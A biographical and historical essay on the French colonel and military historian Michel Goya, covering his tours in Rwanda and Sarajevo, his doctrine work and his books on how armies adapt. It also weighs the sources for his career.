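# Michel Goya: French marine infantry officer, military historian and commentator

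## Enlistment and field service in the marine infantry, from 1983 to the early 2000s

Michel Goya (born 1962) is a retired French Army colonel, a military historian and one of France's best-known commentators on war. He led a platoon in besieged Sarajevo, and later earned a doctorate in history and worked on army doctrine. Readers turn to him for accounts of combat because he knows it as both an officer and a scholar.

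### The army he joined

France still had conscription in 1983. Young men had to serve for a year, and they filled most of the regiments kept ready in France and West Germany for a Soviet attack. By law, conscripts could be sent outside Europe and the French overseas territories only if they volunteered, so for distant interventions, such as those in Africa, the army relied on a smaller body of professional units, chiefly the Foreign Legion, some of the parachute regiments and the troupes de marine.

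Despite their name, the troupes de marine have belonged to the army since 1900. They descend from the colonial troops that conquered and garrisoned the French empire. They have their own infantry, artillery, armour and paratroops, and their infantrymen are nicknamed *marsouins* (porpoises). Sonnic's *Opex Tacaud* (2021), a regimental veterans' account of Chad in 1978, gives a fair sample of their work in the years before Goya enlisted. At Salal, in April 1978, a marine armoured squadron fighting beside the Chadian army had two men killed and ten wounded in four days. A company of the 3rd Marine Infantry Regiment (3e RIMa) lost another man there the following week. An officer who chose the branch could expect service of this kind, in small units far from home and often beside a local army of doubtful quality.

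By the 1990s the division between the army's professional and conscript halves had become less clear. Conscripts who volunteered also served in Bosnia, and one of them, Lorentz, published his diary as *Appelé en Yougoslavie* (1995). President Chirac announced the end of conscription in 1996, the year Goya went to Sarajevo for the second time.

### From the ranks to a commission

Most future French officers of Goya's generation who wanted a full career aimed for Saint-Cyr, which recruits students by competitive examination. Serving soldiers and non-commissioned officers can instead become officers through the École militaire interarmes (EMIA), on the same site at Coëtquidan in Brittany. The course lasts two years and the classes are small. Theatrum Belli's *EMIA : La 55e promotion prend pour parrain le colonel Michel Vallette d'Osia* reports 83 cadets in the class that entered in 2015. A graduate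 starts as a junior lieutenant and leads a platoon (*section*) of about thirty soldiers. As a captain, he may command a company of three or four platoons. The next ranks are *chef de bataillon* (equivalent to major), lieutenant-colonel and colonel.

The fullest outline of Goya's service in this period is Aspen France's *Michel Goya*, a speaker's biography for a lunch debate in October 2022. According to it, he was born on 19 April 1962 at Montaut, in south-western France, studied literature, joined the army in 1983 and entered the EMIA as a cadet in 1988. In 1990 he became a lieutenant and chose the troupes de marine. The biography does not include his unit or rank during the roughly five years he served before entering the EMIA.

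Aspen France also calls him *major* of the Valmy class, which here means the top graduate, not the military rank. Cadets choose their branch in order of merit, so graduating first would have given him his pick of everything on offer. The claim is plausible, since biographies of this sort usually come from the speaker or his publisher, but no second source supports it.

Goya's regiments are harder to identify than his deployments. Aspen France mentions key command functions but doesn't name them. The publisher's biography on the bookseller Vivlio's page for *L'armée française* lists New Caledonia, Rwanda, Sarajevo and the Central African Republic, but gives no dates or units.

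### New Caledonia and Rwanda

New Caledonia is a French territory in the Pacific, so service there is not an external operation in the strict sense. The army keeps a marine infantry regiment on the islands and rotates young officers through it. The Ministère des Armées' *Biographie du général Yves Métayer* records a posting there as a platoon leader in 1996. The missing date matters in Goya's case because the territory went through something close to civil war between supporters and opponents of independence from 1984 to 1988. A soldier's tour in those years would have been very different from a lieutenant's tour after the peace agreement of June 1988.

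People still argue about the deployment to Rwanda. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), made up largely of Tutsi exiles, invaded the country. France supported the government of President Juvénal Habyarimana and launched Operation Noroît, officially to protect French and other foreign residents. *Reconnaissance de l'opération Noroît comme OPEX*, a written question from the deputy Fabien Di Filippo to the armed forces minister, dates the operation from 4 October 1990 to December 1993 and complains that the state did not recognise its veterans as having served in an external operation.

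The dates given for Goya's own service in Rwanda, June to August 1992, come from a weak source. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023) records a Twitter user's note, which in turn cites French Wikipedia. The dates are consistent with the other evidence, however. A campaigning archive's entry for the radio programme *Nos armées ont-elles peur de faire la guerre ?* (France Génocide Tutsi, 2019) describes him as a lieutenant in Rwanda in 1992. Cussac's *Lettre à Monsieur le Ministre de la Défense, Kigali* (1992), written by the French defence attaché on 29 October, concerns the withdrawal of a company that had reinforced Noroît.

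He briefly described his work there in that 2019 broadcast, saying "we were supporting the Rwandan army from a distance, with artillery batteries" and adding that the French were not on the front line. France Génocide Tutsi treats the remark as an admission that French soldiers fought the RPF directly, contrary to the official version that they only advised and trained. The quoted words do not quite establish that, because they leave open who fired the guns. France certainly did send guns. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre au Rwanda*, a notice of a book by Colonel Dominique Delort, explains that the French Chief of the Defence Staff sent Delort to assess the situation, and that he found the Rwandan army unable to contain a serious attack. Paris decided to provide fire support, a battery of 105 mm howitzers arrived, and the French began training Rwandans to operate it. Goya seems to have been blunter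 in a later text on the operation. According to France Génocide Tutsi's hostile summary, he wrote that French soldiers with an artillery battery stopped the RPF's offensive, and he judged the result a military victory and a political failure. The summary also says he stressed that the president alone decides on these wars, which are called external operations.

In 1994, after Noroît had ended, Hutu extremists in the Rwandan state and army organised the genocide of the Tutsi. This raised the question of whether those who had earlier helped that army were complicit. Goya addressed it in a blog post sarcastically titled *Je suis complice de génocide mais je me soigne* ("I am an accomplice to genocide but I am getting treatment") and dedicated to a corporal, Eric Gaubert. Smith (2021), in *Des mémoires « irréconciliables » du Rwanda au sein de l'armée française ?*, dates the post to July 2017.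 He lists it beside Delort's book and refers readers who want a more critical view of the period to another author, General Jean Varret, who had run French military cooperation and resigned because he disagreed with the policy.

Drawing on the Duclert report, a 2021 study of the French archives by a commission of historians, Smith describes how the president's personal military staff, the special forces and Goya's own branch, the troupes de marine, overrode more cautious officers in Paris and Kigali. One marine parachute regiment, the 1er RPIMa, became the mainstay of the French effort. The commission found damning French responsibilities but rejected the charge of complicity in genocide. Smith does not connect Goya with the officers who pressed for deeper involvement, and a lieutenant on a summer tour did not set policy. Goya's testimony is much more useful for learning what French troops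 did on the ground in 1992 than why they were there.

### Sarajevo, July 1993 to January 1994

Sarajevo is the best documented of his tours. Bosnian Serb forces had besieged the city since the spring of 1992, and the United Nations had sent a protection force (FORPRONU, its French acronym). Chemins de mémoire (2019), a history site of the French defence ministry, describes the contingent in the city around the start of 1993 as an Egyptian, a Ukrainian and a French battalion under a French-led staff. The first French battalion there came from the 9th Marine Infantry Division, and a battalion built around the Foreign Legion's parachute regiment relieved it in January. Thiéblemont's *Contextes politiques, militaires et tactiques* (2001), a study for the defence ministry, covers how French troops came to be there, with chapters on "the European failure" and the "humanitarian spiral" that followed.

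Goya arrived in July 1993 and left in January 1994. His task was to protect civilians and counter snipers. Both the months and the task are given in Theatrum Belli's *(Re)Découvrez le conflit des Balkans avec le colonel Michel Goya comme guide*, an advertisement for a tour he was to lead, and in the credits of *Défaut d'ingérence*, a radio documentary by Kropotkine and Leroy. The credits also list him as platoon leader and deputy officer.

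The unit was infantry battalion no. 4, which entered the city with 200 men. *La lutte contre les snipers à Sarajevo* (Mazauric, 2019) reconstructs its fight against the snipers and quotes Goya at length. The battalion stood between the Serb and Bosnian armies and took hundreds of shots a day. In Mazauric's reading, the gunmen wanted to wear down its morale and keep it from doing its work, rather than destroy it. He does not say which army they belonged to. The mission was difficult because it had no declared enemy. UN troops could shoot back at a man in a window, but they had no mandate to attack the force that had put him there, so the shooting could continue for as long as someone found it useful.

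The French campaign had two phases. The first began on 7 July and the second on 1 October, after a sniper wounded a mechanic in the car park at Skenderija, the sports complex that served as the battalion's base. At first the battalion kept teams on alert and sent them out when firing began, but this failed because the snipers kept moving. It then set up permanent posts with marksmen ready to fire around the clock, some of them in armchairs salvaged nearby. Chemins de mémoire adds that marksmen in heavy helmets and flak vests were slow and awkward getting into position and tired quickly.

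Finding the gunman was harder than hitting him. Telescopic sights and thermal cameras often failed against good camouflage, so soldiers also listened for his shots. A rifle bullet travels faster than sound, so a man near its path hears the crack of the bullet before the report of the rifle. Mazauric's rule of 330 metres for every second between the two underestimates the distance because it ignores the bullet's flight time. At 500 metres, the report takes about 1.5 seconds to arrive and a bullet averaging 700 metres per second takes about 0.7, so the listener counts 0.8 seconds and estimates the distance at roughly 265 metres. Echoes between buildings made the gunman even harder to locate.

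By his own account, Goya worked on the next step, getting information from the man who saw something to the man who could shoot. He put everyone on a common radio net, asked the sentries to report each attack as precisely as they could, and had the rest of the battalion pass whatever they noticed to the guard. This did not work, because sentries under fire gave such vague descriptions that the guard needed several minutes to understand them and work out roughly where the shots came from, by which time the sniper could be gone.

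Goya had a soldier who drew well sketch everything around Skenderija, down to the individual windows. Each building received a first name and each window a number. Goya measured the distance to every building with a laser rangefinder, and the battalion distributed photocopies of the sketches, with a reduced version for the sentries. A frightened man then had to say only a name and a number, and the marksman could read off the range instead of estimating it. The French also logged the times and calibres of shots, and saw from these records that firing increased at night and at mealtimes.

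Shipping containers also shielded the living quarters, plastic sheeting across the streets blocked the snipers' view, and armoured vehicles escorted pedestrians along the avenue notorious for sniper fire. To shoot back, the French had vehicles with 20 mm cannon and a 12.7 mm McMillan rifle that could pierce walls. According to Mazauric, Goya concluded that the simplest tactics often take the longest to set up and perfect.

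Goya is the only source for the radio net and the sketch. Mazauric adds surrounding detail, but he relies on Goya and gives no figures for snipers hit or French casualties before and after. The story convincingly shows how a small unit solved a communication problem, but whether fewer people were shot as a result is unknown.

### Behaviour under fire, and the later tours

Goya has since written a first-person account of a battle that French troops fought in Sarajevo sixteen months after he left. The narrator of *Assaut*, an extract from his later book *Sous le feu*, is Lieutenant Héluin of the 3e RIMa. On 27 May 1995 Héluin's platoon retook a French post by the Vrbanja bridge that Bosnian Serb soldiers had seized during the night. Kropotkine and Leroy confirm the date, the regiment and the company commander, Captain François Lecointre. The details from inside the fight come from Héluin's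 memory, as written by Goya.

It also describes well how people react under fire. Héluin's plan lasts two and a half minutes, until barbed wire stops the leading squad. Two unwounded men go limp. Héluin's rifle will not fire, and it never occurs to him that he may have forgotten to cock it. At first he takes in the whole scene, then he sees only the gap through which he must throw a grenade. Barely ten of some thirty men reach the post with him. Near the end he finds a marine standing alone in front of the last building and asks him why. The man answers that this was where he was supposed to be at the end. The platoon and its supports fired more than 4,000 rounds over about a hectare, and two Frenchmen died and seventeen were wounded.

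The experiences of Goya's sentries in 1993 and Héluin's marine in 1995 suggest that men under stress see and speak badly, but can still use something short and concrete that they learned beforehand, such as a number on a window or a place to stand. The politics had changed by 1995, when Bosnian soldiers guided the French to the post and covered their attack, and the French were ordered to take a specific position from a specific opponent.

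Goya returned to Sarajevo from October 1996 to March 1997, after the Dayton peace agreement, this time under NATO. Theatrum Belli describes the task only as stabilisation and assigns the whole tour to the Implementation Force. That force handed over to the Stabilisation Force in December 1996, so he must have served under both. Neither biography gives his rank or function on this tour.

Goya's service in the Central African Republic is the least documented of his deployments. France had kept troops there since well before he became an officer. UNABCC, a French association of cavalry and tank veterans, dates the arrangement to June 1981, when Paris set up a force to build up the national army. France also used its bases at Bangui and Bouar for training and to launch interventions in Chad, Gabon, Zaire, Rwanda and Congo. Mutinies in the Central African army later led to a series of French operations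 in the capital. The French Army, in its own history, attributes the long involvement to colonial ties, geopolitical and economic interests, and humanitarian and democratic concerns. Aspen France lists Goya as having served in Operation Cigogne, which followed the mutinies of 1996 and 1997, but does not say when he arrived or what he commanded. By 2004 he was a *chef de bataillon*, according to the French national library's author record, BnF's *Michel Goya*, and was working at the army's doctrine centre while writing a thesis.

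## Doctrine posts, a doctorate and the first books, from the early 2000s to 2014

In 2004 Goya worked at the army's doctrine centre, the Centre de doctrine d'emploi des forces (CDEF). Its officers wrote doctrine and collected lessons from operations, a task the French call *retour d'expérience*, or RETEX. In principle, units report what worked and what didn't, the centre compares the reports, and useful findings go back to the units as doctrine and training. According to the CDEF's *Heracles 44* (2011), the army staff led this process and the CDEF coordinated it.

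Goya's desk covered Asia and the Middle East. France had stayed out of the war in Iraq, so he had to study it secondhand. The CDEF's *Les fantômes furieux de Falloujah* (2006), on the American capture of that city, drew on French liaison officers in the United States, American military journals and the internet. It lists Goya, by then a lieutenant-colonel, as one of three contacts for readers.

He then advised the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads all the French armed forces. He advised on doctrine according to Vivlio, but on history according to a seminar notice from Ifri (2012), a French institute of international relations. Neither source names the chief, who was probably General Jean-Louis Georgelin. Georgelin held the office from 2006 to 2010 and wrote the preface to Goya's *Res militaris* (2010). Goya signed that book as a colonel, so he was promoted to that rank between late 2006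 and 2010.

From there he moved to IRSEM, the defence ministry's research institute, to direct its work on "new conflicts". The institute also supports younger scholars, including Lafaye, whose *Curriculum vitae* lists a grant in 2012 and 2013 for his research on French army engineers in Afghanistan.

The sources differ on when Goya returned to the CDEF, and the month is uncertain. Ifri lists him at IRSEM on 22 November 2012. Lafaye, who worked for the CDEF's research office as a reserve officer for about twenty days a year, says Goya ran that office from 2012 to 2014. Both are right if he changed jobs in the last weeks of 2012. Alternatively, Ifri may have used an old biography, as Vivlio does when it calls him a director at IRSEM on its page for a book that covers the French campaign in Mali up to 2022. Lafaye is the better source for the order of the posts because he worked for Goya and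 for the officers before and after him.

Goya also taught during these years at the École de guerre, the staff college for mid-career officers, and the École pratique des hautes études, a research university in Paris. In 2012 he sat on the editorial board of Inflexions, an army journal, with François Lecointre, who had commanded the company at the Vrbanja bridge and was by then a general.

### The doctorate

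Goya wrote a dissertation, a book and a doctoral thesis on the tactical evolution of the French army. He submitted the 144-page dissertation, *Le processus d'évolution tactique de l'armée française pendant la Grande Guerre* (2002), for the *maîtrise*, a fourth-year university degree. The book, *La Chair et l'acier* ("Flesh and Steel"), came out in 2004. His 552-page thesis, *Le chemin de la victoire* (2008), covered the years 1871 to 1918 and earned him a doctorate in history from Paris IV-Sorbonne. Georges-Henri Soutou supervised both the dissertation and the thesis.

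The book appeared four years before the thesis, though English-language reviewers tend to describe it as a product of the thesis. Goya was already a doctoral student when it came out and must have drawn on the same research. His publisher reissued it as *L'invention de la guerre moderne* (2014). The English edition, *Flesh and Steel during the Great War* (2018), has a foreword by the historian Hew Strachan.

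### How the army of 1914 became the army of 1918

Goya wanted to explain how the French army, an organisation with a reputation for rigidity, changed so much in the middle of the First World War. In August 1914 its infantrymen wore red trousers and carried rifles and bayonets, with very few machine guns. Their artillery support was the 75, a good light field gun whose crews fired at what they could see. In a lecture on the book, also called *La chair et l'acier*, Goya compared this army to Napoleon's. By 1918 the troops wore steel helmets, travelled by lorry and attacked with support from tanks and aircraft.

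He describes the process as a loop that starts from practice, meaning what a unit actually knows how to do in combat, most of it unwritten habit. When practice fails, the men in contact with the enemy improvise, and their analyses and proposals go up to general headquarters. Regulations come back down, and units train on them until they become new habits. The war ministry was also involved, and it was often in conflict with headquarters and the fighting troops, as they were with each other, especially early on, when men at the front were discovering a kind of war that their superiors didn't know.

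The French army adapted fastest at the beginning of the war. Goya (2014) writes in *L'armée française et la révolution militaire de la Première Guerre mondiale* that modern rifles, machine guns and quick-firing artillery killed about 80,000 French soldiers between 13 and 30 August 1914. Two weeks after the worst defeats, at the Marne, the French were breaking up German attacks with their 75 mm guns instead of charging without support. They took observation balloons out of the fortresses to direct the guns and used telephones to pass on corrections.

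In his lecture, Goya gives two reasons for this speed. The high command dismissed 40 per cent of its generals and promoted officers who had proved themselves in battle. Ideas that officers had tried before the war also spread quickly through their personal networks, and units wrote fairly honest reports after each operation. It must have helped that none of these first changes needed a new weapon or a new theory of how to win.

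Those took years. An attacker who fired enough shells could usually take the first line of trenches, but he then had to cross broken ground on foot while the defender brought up reserves by rail. In 1915 headquarters tried to break through all the German lines in one rush, and kept trying until the Champagne offensive failed that autumn. By then the French had taken half their losses for the entire war. On the Somme in 1916 they took one position at a time, with a long bombardment before each, but the Germans dug new positions faster than the French could move their guns forward. General Nivelle tried a single rush again in April 1917, with better artillery, but his assault troops were stopped at the first position. When he persisted, soldiers refused to attack.

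On this account, the French learned small things faster than large ones. A unit could change how it crossed a field within days, but a doctrine lasted until a great offensive had failed, and its replacement usually came with new leaders.

### The tanks, from Berry-au-Bac to La Malmaison

Tanks went through the loop within a year. Colonel Estienne had pushed for an armoured vehicle that could carry an attack across barbed wire and shell holes, and the first two French models appeared in autumn 1916. They moved at 4 to 5 kilometres an hour and could run for eight hours. On 16 April 1917, 121 of them left their waiting positions at Berry-au-Bac. The French lost 76 of these tanks, or 63 per cent, and gained nothing.

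The French army used tanks again two weeks later, and then on 23 October at La Malmaison, this time in close support of the infantry. Goya calls the success modest but real, and above all promising. By 1918 the army could reinforce an ordinary infantry division with a battalion of light Renault FT-17s, which lorries could carry to the front.

The comparison would be stronger if Goya gave tank losses for La Malmaison as well as for Berry-au-Bac. The army had also begun to fight a different kind of battle by October, so better tank tactics cannot fully explain the improvement.

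General Pétain, who replaced Nivelle in May 1917, had given up on the single decisive breakthrough. His troops were to seize the first enemy position, which they could do almost every time, then stop and attack elsewhere. Goya compares him to a light boxer who wears down a heavyweight with quick blows. To keep up these attacks, the French had to move men and guns along the front faster than the Germans could move their reserves.

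Motor vehicles made this possible. The French Army had 9,000 in 1914 and 88,000 in 1918, when Germany had barely 40,000. Headquarters could call on twenty transport groups, each able to carry a division's infantry, and on a general reserve that held 40 per cent of the artillery. Gunners had also learned to calculate their aim instead of firing ranging shots for days. Batteries could now arrive at the last moment and bombard for a few hours, just long enough to neutralise the defenders, so attackers could surprise the enemy again. The infantry also gained firepower, going from one man with an automatic weapon for every 400 riflemen in 1914 to one for every five by 1917.

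In *Flesh and Steel during the Great War*, a review for the Western Front Association, Andy Grainger writes that, in Goya's view, the earlier commander-in-chief Joffre had left subordinates to put new methods into effect, while Pétain saw to it himself. Roberts, in *Book Review*, written for the Australian Army, notes that a few sceptical officers resisted Pétain's defensive doctrine and suffered setbacks in the German offensives of spring 1918.

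### What reviewers made of it

Roads to the Great War (2025) calls the book "paradigm-changing" and places it among the works that raised the French army's standing with historians. The main complaint is about readability. Voisey's *Book Review* (2026), in the journal of a British machine-gun research association, considers the book essential but finds its structure "rather impenetrable" in places and thinks readers need to know the French army and theories of military innovation already. Grainger and Roberts, who reviewed the same translation, found it easy to read. Grainger also says Goya left the army in 2009, but his later posts rule this out.

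Roberts praises Goya for treating learning as a human process, shaped by people's rivalries. Before 1914, infantry, cavalry and artillery officers mostly worked independently of one another, and factions within the army argued over doctrine, so the French had thought hard about the next war without agreeing on how to fight it. The same rivalries later slowed the development of the tank force.

Goya claims too much about the war's outcome. One section of his 2014 article is headed "The French motorised army wins the war". His figures show convincingly how the French became able to attack repeatedly in 1918, but they cannot establish how much this contributed to the victory. By that summer the Germans had also worn out many of their best divisions in their own offensives, and American troops were arriving in great numbers. Elsewhere in the article he is more careful, and gives the British and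 German armies an equal part in the military revolution.

### Iraq

At the CDEF, Goya could watch the same process in an ongoing war. The Fallujah study covers the Americans' failed attempt to take the city in April 2004 and their successful one in November. In April the US Marines went in with too few men while civilians were still in the city, two new Iraqi battalions collapsed, and Washington called off the attack after about two weeks. Before the second attempt, the Americans spent months using air strikes and deception and pressing the inhabitants to leave. They then overcame the defenders in a week and searched some 50,000 buildings one by one. The CDEF puts the dead at 71 Americans and about 1,000 insurgents.

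The study attributes the result to realistic training beforehand and fast adaptation during the fighting. For example, the Americans removed anti-tank missiles from their Bradley armoured vehicles because the launchers drew rocket fire and the crews had little use for them. The study argues that urban combat required many small adjustments but no technical revolution, except perhaps in aerial and ground robots. It is more doubtful about the aftermath, when the Marines registered and controlled returning residents in a way that resembled French methods in Algiers in 1957. People coming home to a ruined city were unlikely to become friendlier.

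The army restricted the study's circulation. Two years later Goya published *Irak: les armées du chaos* (2008), a tactical analysis of guerrilla and counter-guerrilla operations from the first attacks in the Sunni areas in spring 2003 to the American troop surge of 2007. He judged the surge a relative success, cautious partly because the Americans had won the battle of Fallujah without resolving the wider war.

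*Res militaris* is about the use of armed forces in the twenty-first century, and the defence ministry's library files it under France's part in the Gulf War of 1990–91 and the French forces since 2000. Goya addressed a similar subject at the Ifri seminar of November 2012, where he and Colonel Jean-Christophe Noël, a fighter pilot, were to draw lessons from twenty years of operations on land and in the air.

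### Israel and Hezbollah

The link between Goya's doctrine work and his books is clearest for Lebanon. On 12 July 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement with its own armed force, killed eight Israeli soldiers and captured two. The war that followed lasted 33 days. The CDEF's *La guerre de juillet* (2006) was ready by 18 October, and the library's record lists only Goya's name. In December he presented the first military lessons at a study day, according to the published proceedings, the FRS's *La dernière guerre du Liban ?*. A journal article and a book came later.

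Only weeks before the war, the Israeli staff had rehearsed a week of air strikes followed by an invasion by three armoured divisions. The government kept the air strikes but dropped the invasion because it feared casualties and another long occupation. Air power dealt quickly with the long-range launchers but could not stop the short-range rockets that fell on northern Israel every day. Ground troops then went in by stages, and the general offensive began only four days before the ceasefire.

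Years of policing the Palestinian territories had not prepared Israeli soldiers for Hezbollah, whose men fought from villages and tunnels and fired anti-tank missiles at almost anything, including houses where soldiers had taken shelter. One such strike at Debel on 9 August killed nine reservists. Anti-tank weapons caused about half of Israel's losses, which the CDEF puts at 120 dead. Because money had shifted towards high technology, the reservists' compulsory service had fallen from 30 days to 14, and much of their equipment dated from the 1970s.

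Goya reached the study's most striking figure, a cost of $10 million for each Hezbollah fighter killed, by dividing an estimated $6 billion for the war by 600 dead. Hezbollah did not publish its losses, so the 600 is the top of an Israeli estimate. Cost per death is also an odd measure of efficiency for a study that elsewhere gives little weight to casualty ratios against an enemy who accepts losses and does not surrender. The stronger evidence is that Israel did not achieve its announced aims of recovering the two soldiers, killing Hezbollah's leader and dismantling the movement.

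Goya presented the study as a first analysis, based on open sources still full of emotion and special interests, and asked for a fuller one later. In the article, *Fury and Amazement*, he blamed Israel's leaders for deciding that the age of major military threats was over and building their strategy around public order. *Israël contre le Hezbollah* (2013), his book with Brillant, extends the criticism to Western armies in general. It compares the war with the Western coalitions' difficulties in Afghanistan and Iraq and treats 2006 as the end of a strategic era in which technical superiority had seemed to promise victory.

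Its subtitle, "chronicle of a defeat foretold", is harsher than Goya's 2006 study. In that study he wrote of a "relative failure", noted that Hezbollah would find it harder to attack across the border, and expected the Israelis to recover, as they had after earlier crises such as 1973. That expectation fits his history of the French army better than the subtitle does, because the French also started with the wrong army in 1914, though they had four years to change it, compared with the Israelis' 33 days.

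## Leaving the army and writing independently, 2014 to 2021

Goya ran the CDEF's research office until 2014 and probably left the army then or soon afterwards. He mentioned his departure to deputies in 2021 but gave neither a date nor a reason. By 2018 he was a retired colonel, according to the editorial page of *Dire*, an issue of the army journal *Inflexions*. Aspen France dates his promotion to colonel to 2009. He stayed on the journal's board, kept up his blog and wrote more history. The National Assembly introduced him in 2020 as an independent researcher.

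One possible motive is the trouble he had publishing in uniform. He described it to the researcher Matthieu Chillaud in February 2014, but did not say that it made him want to leave. Chillaud's article in the same issue quotes him at length.

### The blog and the duty of reserve

Until 2005, French soldiers needed the minister's permission to publish on political or international subjects. A new statute abolished this rule but kept the duty of reserve, a limit on public speech. No law defines this duty, so a soldier learns only after publishing whether he has breached it. Claire Legras, a jurist at the defence ministry, explains in Inflexions that judges consider the soldier's rank, the size of the audience, the tone, and whether he used his position to lend weight to a personal view.

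Working as a researcher gave an officer little protection from punishment for public criticism. Jean-Hugues Matelly, a gendarmerie officer who also worked with a civilian research laboratory, lost his commission after criticising a reform that parliament was debating. In January 2011 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled his dismissal as too harsh. But in its ruling, reproduced in the Revue générale du droit, the court accepted that he deserved some punishment and held that collaborating with academics did not give an officer the same freedom of expression as them.

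Goya had published without particular difficulty at the CDEF and on the staff of the Chief of the Defence Staff. At IRSEM he published a lot, appeared on television and started "La voie de l'épée". By his own account, the chief's head of office forbade him to print an article on Afghanistan in the institute's first newsletter. Goya threatened to resign and alerted journalists, and the article came out. After that he asked for permission only once, over a television discussion programme. A new head of office refused, and Goya obeyed. When the same man asked to see all his writing in advance, Goya promised to send him each piece after publication.

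The worst clash came in 2011, after Goya told a conference that the current reforms of the armed forces were mainly about saving money, and a blog printed extracts. According to Goya, who quoted the letter from memory, the Chief of the Defence Staff then wrote to the minister that there had been Matelly in the gendarmerie, that there was now Goya in the army, and that there should be no more military researchers. Theatrum Belli's *La Liberté d'expression des militaires d'aujourd'hui*, a comment from that autumn, makes his account more credible because it names the same two men and says the experiment of using serving officers as researchers seemed compromised.

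A blog suited someone in this position because no editor had to approve a post. Defence blogs were fairly new in France, where a journalist had started the first in 2007. Arnaud Planiol, also in Inflexions, reports that the ministry's press officers followed journalists' blogs but mostly ignored the others, including those by retired officers such as Goya. Some politicians read Goya's blog. At a hearing in 2020, the deputy Claude de Ganay reminded him of a post in which he had argued that France stopped being a power in 1940, once it had given up the means to intervene abroad.

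Goya's post of 15 February 2019 shows the difference that retirement made. Colonel François-Régis Legrier had just commanded 200 French gunners in Iraq, who supported the capture of Hajin, a Syrian town held by Islamic State. In the *Revue Défense Nationale*, Legrier argued that the coalition had needed six months to beat 2,000 fighters who had no aircraft, and had wrecked the town, because Western governments would not risk their own infantry. He thought a thousand seasoned soldiers could have won in weeks. Goya agreed. Dumoulin (2020), in *Parole des militaires belges*, quotes his argument that "zero deaths" for the West means many deaths among local civilians, from whom the enemy recruits.

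The journal took Legrier's article off its website, which drew more attention to it. The minister called for sanctions, and Legrier's superiors gave him a light one. Dumoulin mentions no official reaction to Goya's post. He writes that Goya had earlier been "sanctioned or 'bothered'" for plain speaking, although Goya himself describes bans and a hostile letter but no formal punishment.

The two colonels had a good but incomplete case. Governments had rejected a large ground intervention in 2016, partly because Islamic State could have presented it as a new crusade. Nobody knows how many civilians an infantry assault on Hajin would have killed.

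### Behaviour under fire

*Sous le feu* ("Under Fire", 2014), subtitled "death as a working hypothesis", is about why soldiers in the same fight behave so differently. Goya argues that the closeness of death pushes people to extremes, so few act as an average soldier would.

He described how people react to danger to a parliamentary inquiry on national resilience (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 59*, 2021). Danger first activates the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and connected to memory. The person then consciously compares the danger with their ability to cope. Someone who feels overwhelmed begins to freeze, and then tends to obey an order or copy the people nearby.

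On this account, training helps by giving a soldier memories to draw on and making him more confident that he can cope. A frightened man also copies his comrades, so whether a squad gets up or stays down may depend on what its corporal does. The fight at the Vrbanja bridge, which Goya retells in the book, fits this well, since some of the marines froze and others kept going.

The theory is better at explaining such behaviour afterwards than at predicting who will freeze. Much of the evidence comes from soldiers' memories, which fear also distorts. Goya recognised a related problem when he told the inquiry that armies cannot properly experiment with combat in peacetime, because exercises leave out death.

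He applies the same ideas to civilians. He said that in besieged Sarajevo about 10 per cent of the population were personally affected and most of the others coped, much as Londoners had during the Blitz, when the panic the authorities expected never came. He therefore thinks French officials underestimate the public. American advice for a terrorist attack is to get away, raise the alarm and, if escape is impossible, fight back, but the French version leaves out fighting back.

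### How armies adapt

*Les vainqueurs* ("The Victors", 2018) extends the argument of *La Chair et l'acier* to the last year of the First World War. Goya presents the French army of 1918 as the strongest and most modern of the Allied armies and credits it with the leading part in the victory. As in his 2014 article, he makes a stronger case that the French army was modern than that it decided the war.

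In his 2021 evidence he gave more reasons for the transformation. Reservists brought civilian skills into the army, and a farmer was the first to get it to use a tracked vehicle. Apart from the tank, nearly all its new equipment came from pre-war prototypes. Commanders tolerated argument, and headquarters revised its doctrine every year, compared with about every twelve years in peacetime.

*S'adapter pour vaincre* ("Adapt to Win", 2019) extends the question to other armies. One of its cases is Prussia, which Goya also described to the inquiry. Prussia was a minor power among the great ones and went a long time without fighting, so it had to learn about war in peacetime. It kept a small standing army and made plans to call up and equip large numbers of citizens quickly, an idea it took from revolutionary France. A permanent general staff kept track of the available men, watched possible enemies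 and rehearsed campaigns on maps and in field exercises. The staff used the results, along with military history, to update its doctrine.

Other countries copied the system but still suffered the shock of 1914. Goya argues that armies had studied their enemies but paid too little attention to their own societies, where technology was changing faster than the armies could absorb it. The Prussian example also includes most of what he recommended for France in 2020: a small active force, a large reserve and a permanent staff to organise it.

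### The hearing of June 2020

On 24 June 2020 Goya appeared before the National Assembly's defence committee with the naval historian Martin Motte and an air force officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Jérôme de Lespinois. Having left the army, Goya was no longer bound by the duty of reserve, which applies to serving officers even when they testify to parliament.

He began with the idea of an army model, meaning how a country organises, equips and supports its forces for the missions it expects. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 62* (2020), he compares a model to a scientific paradigm, which people keep while it solves their problems and must replace when it fails at an important one.

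France built the Fifth Republic's first lasting military model in the 1960s, after decolonisation. It built nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union, with the conscript army in support, and kept overseas bases for the professional units it sent abroad. The model lasted about thirty years, with some surprises. France had to fight an insurgency in Chad from 1969 to 1972, and succeeded. In the 1980s it contained Libya, though this led to a bombing that killed more than fifty French citizens. It gave in to Iran after hostage-takings, killings in Lebanon and an attack in Paris. Goya calls this concession probably the worst failure of the Fifth Republic.

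The model failed in the Gulf War of 1990–91, because France needed a large expeditionary force and would not send conscripts. France then made the army fully professional but continued to buy weapons designed for a war with the Warsaw Pact, each generation costing two to four times as much as the one before. To pay for them, governments cut almost everything else. By 2020 the army had a sixth of the tanks it had in 1990, a quarter of the artillery and half the helicopters. Goya was not sure that it could beat the army of 1990.

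The new model assumed that France would mostly keep order abroad, in stabilisation missions and short coalition wars. The coalitions generally achieved their military aims, but the Americans did 80 per cent of the work, and the approach failed in Afghanistan. Goya argued that since about 2010 the normal tasks had been helping populations (including in France), fighting armed organisations, and confronting hostile states short of open war.

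His main complaint was that France could deploy too small a force. Official plans allowed for 15,000 deployable soldiers and 45 aircraft, enough for two operations the size of Serval, the French intervention in Mali in 2013. Serval had faced some 3,000 lightly equipped fighters. An effort proportional to the American one in Iraq would mean a force of 100,000, made up of 30,000 active soldiers, 15,000 reservists and 55,000 others, whom he described as private soldiers, militiamen and mercenaries.

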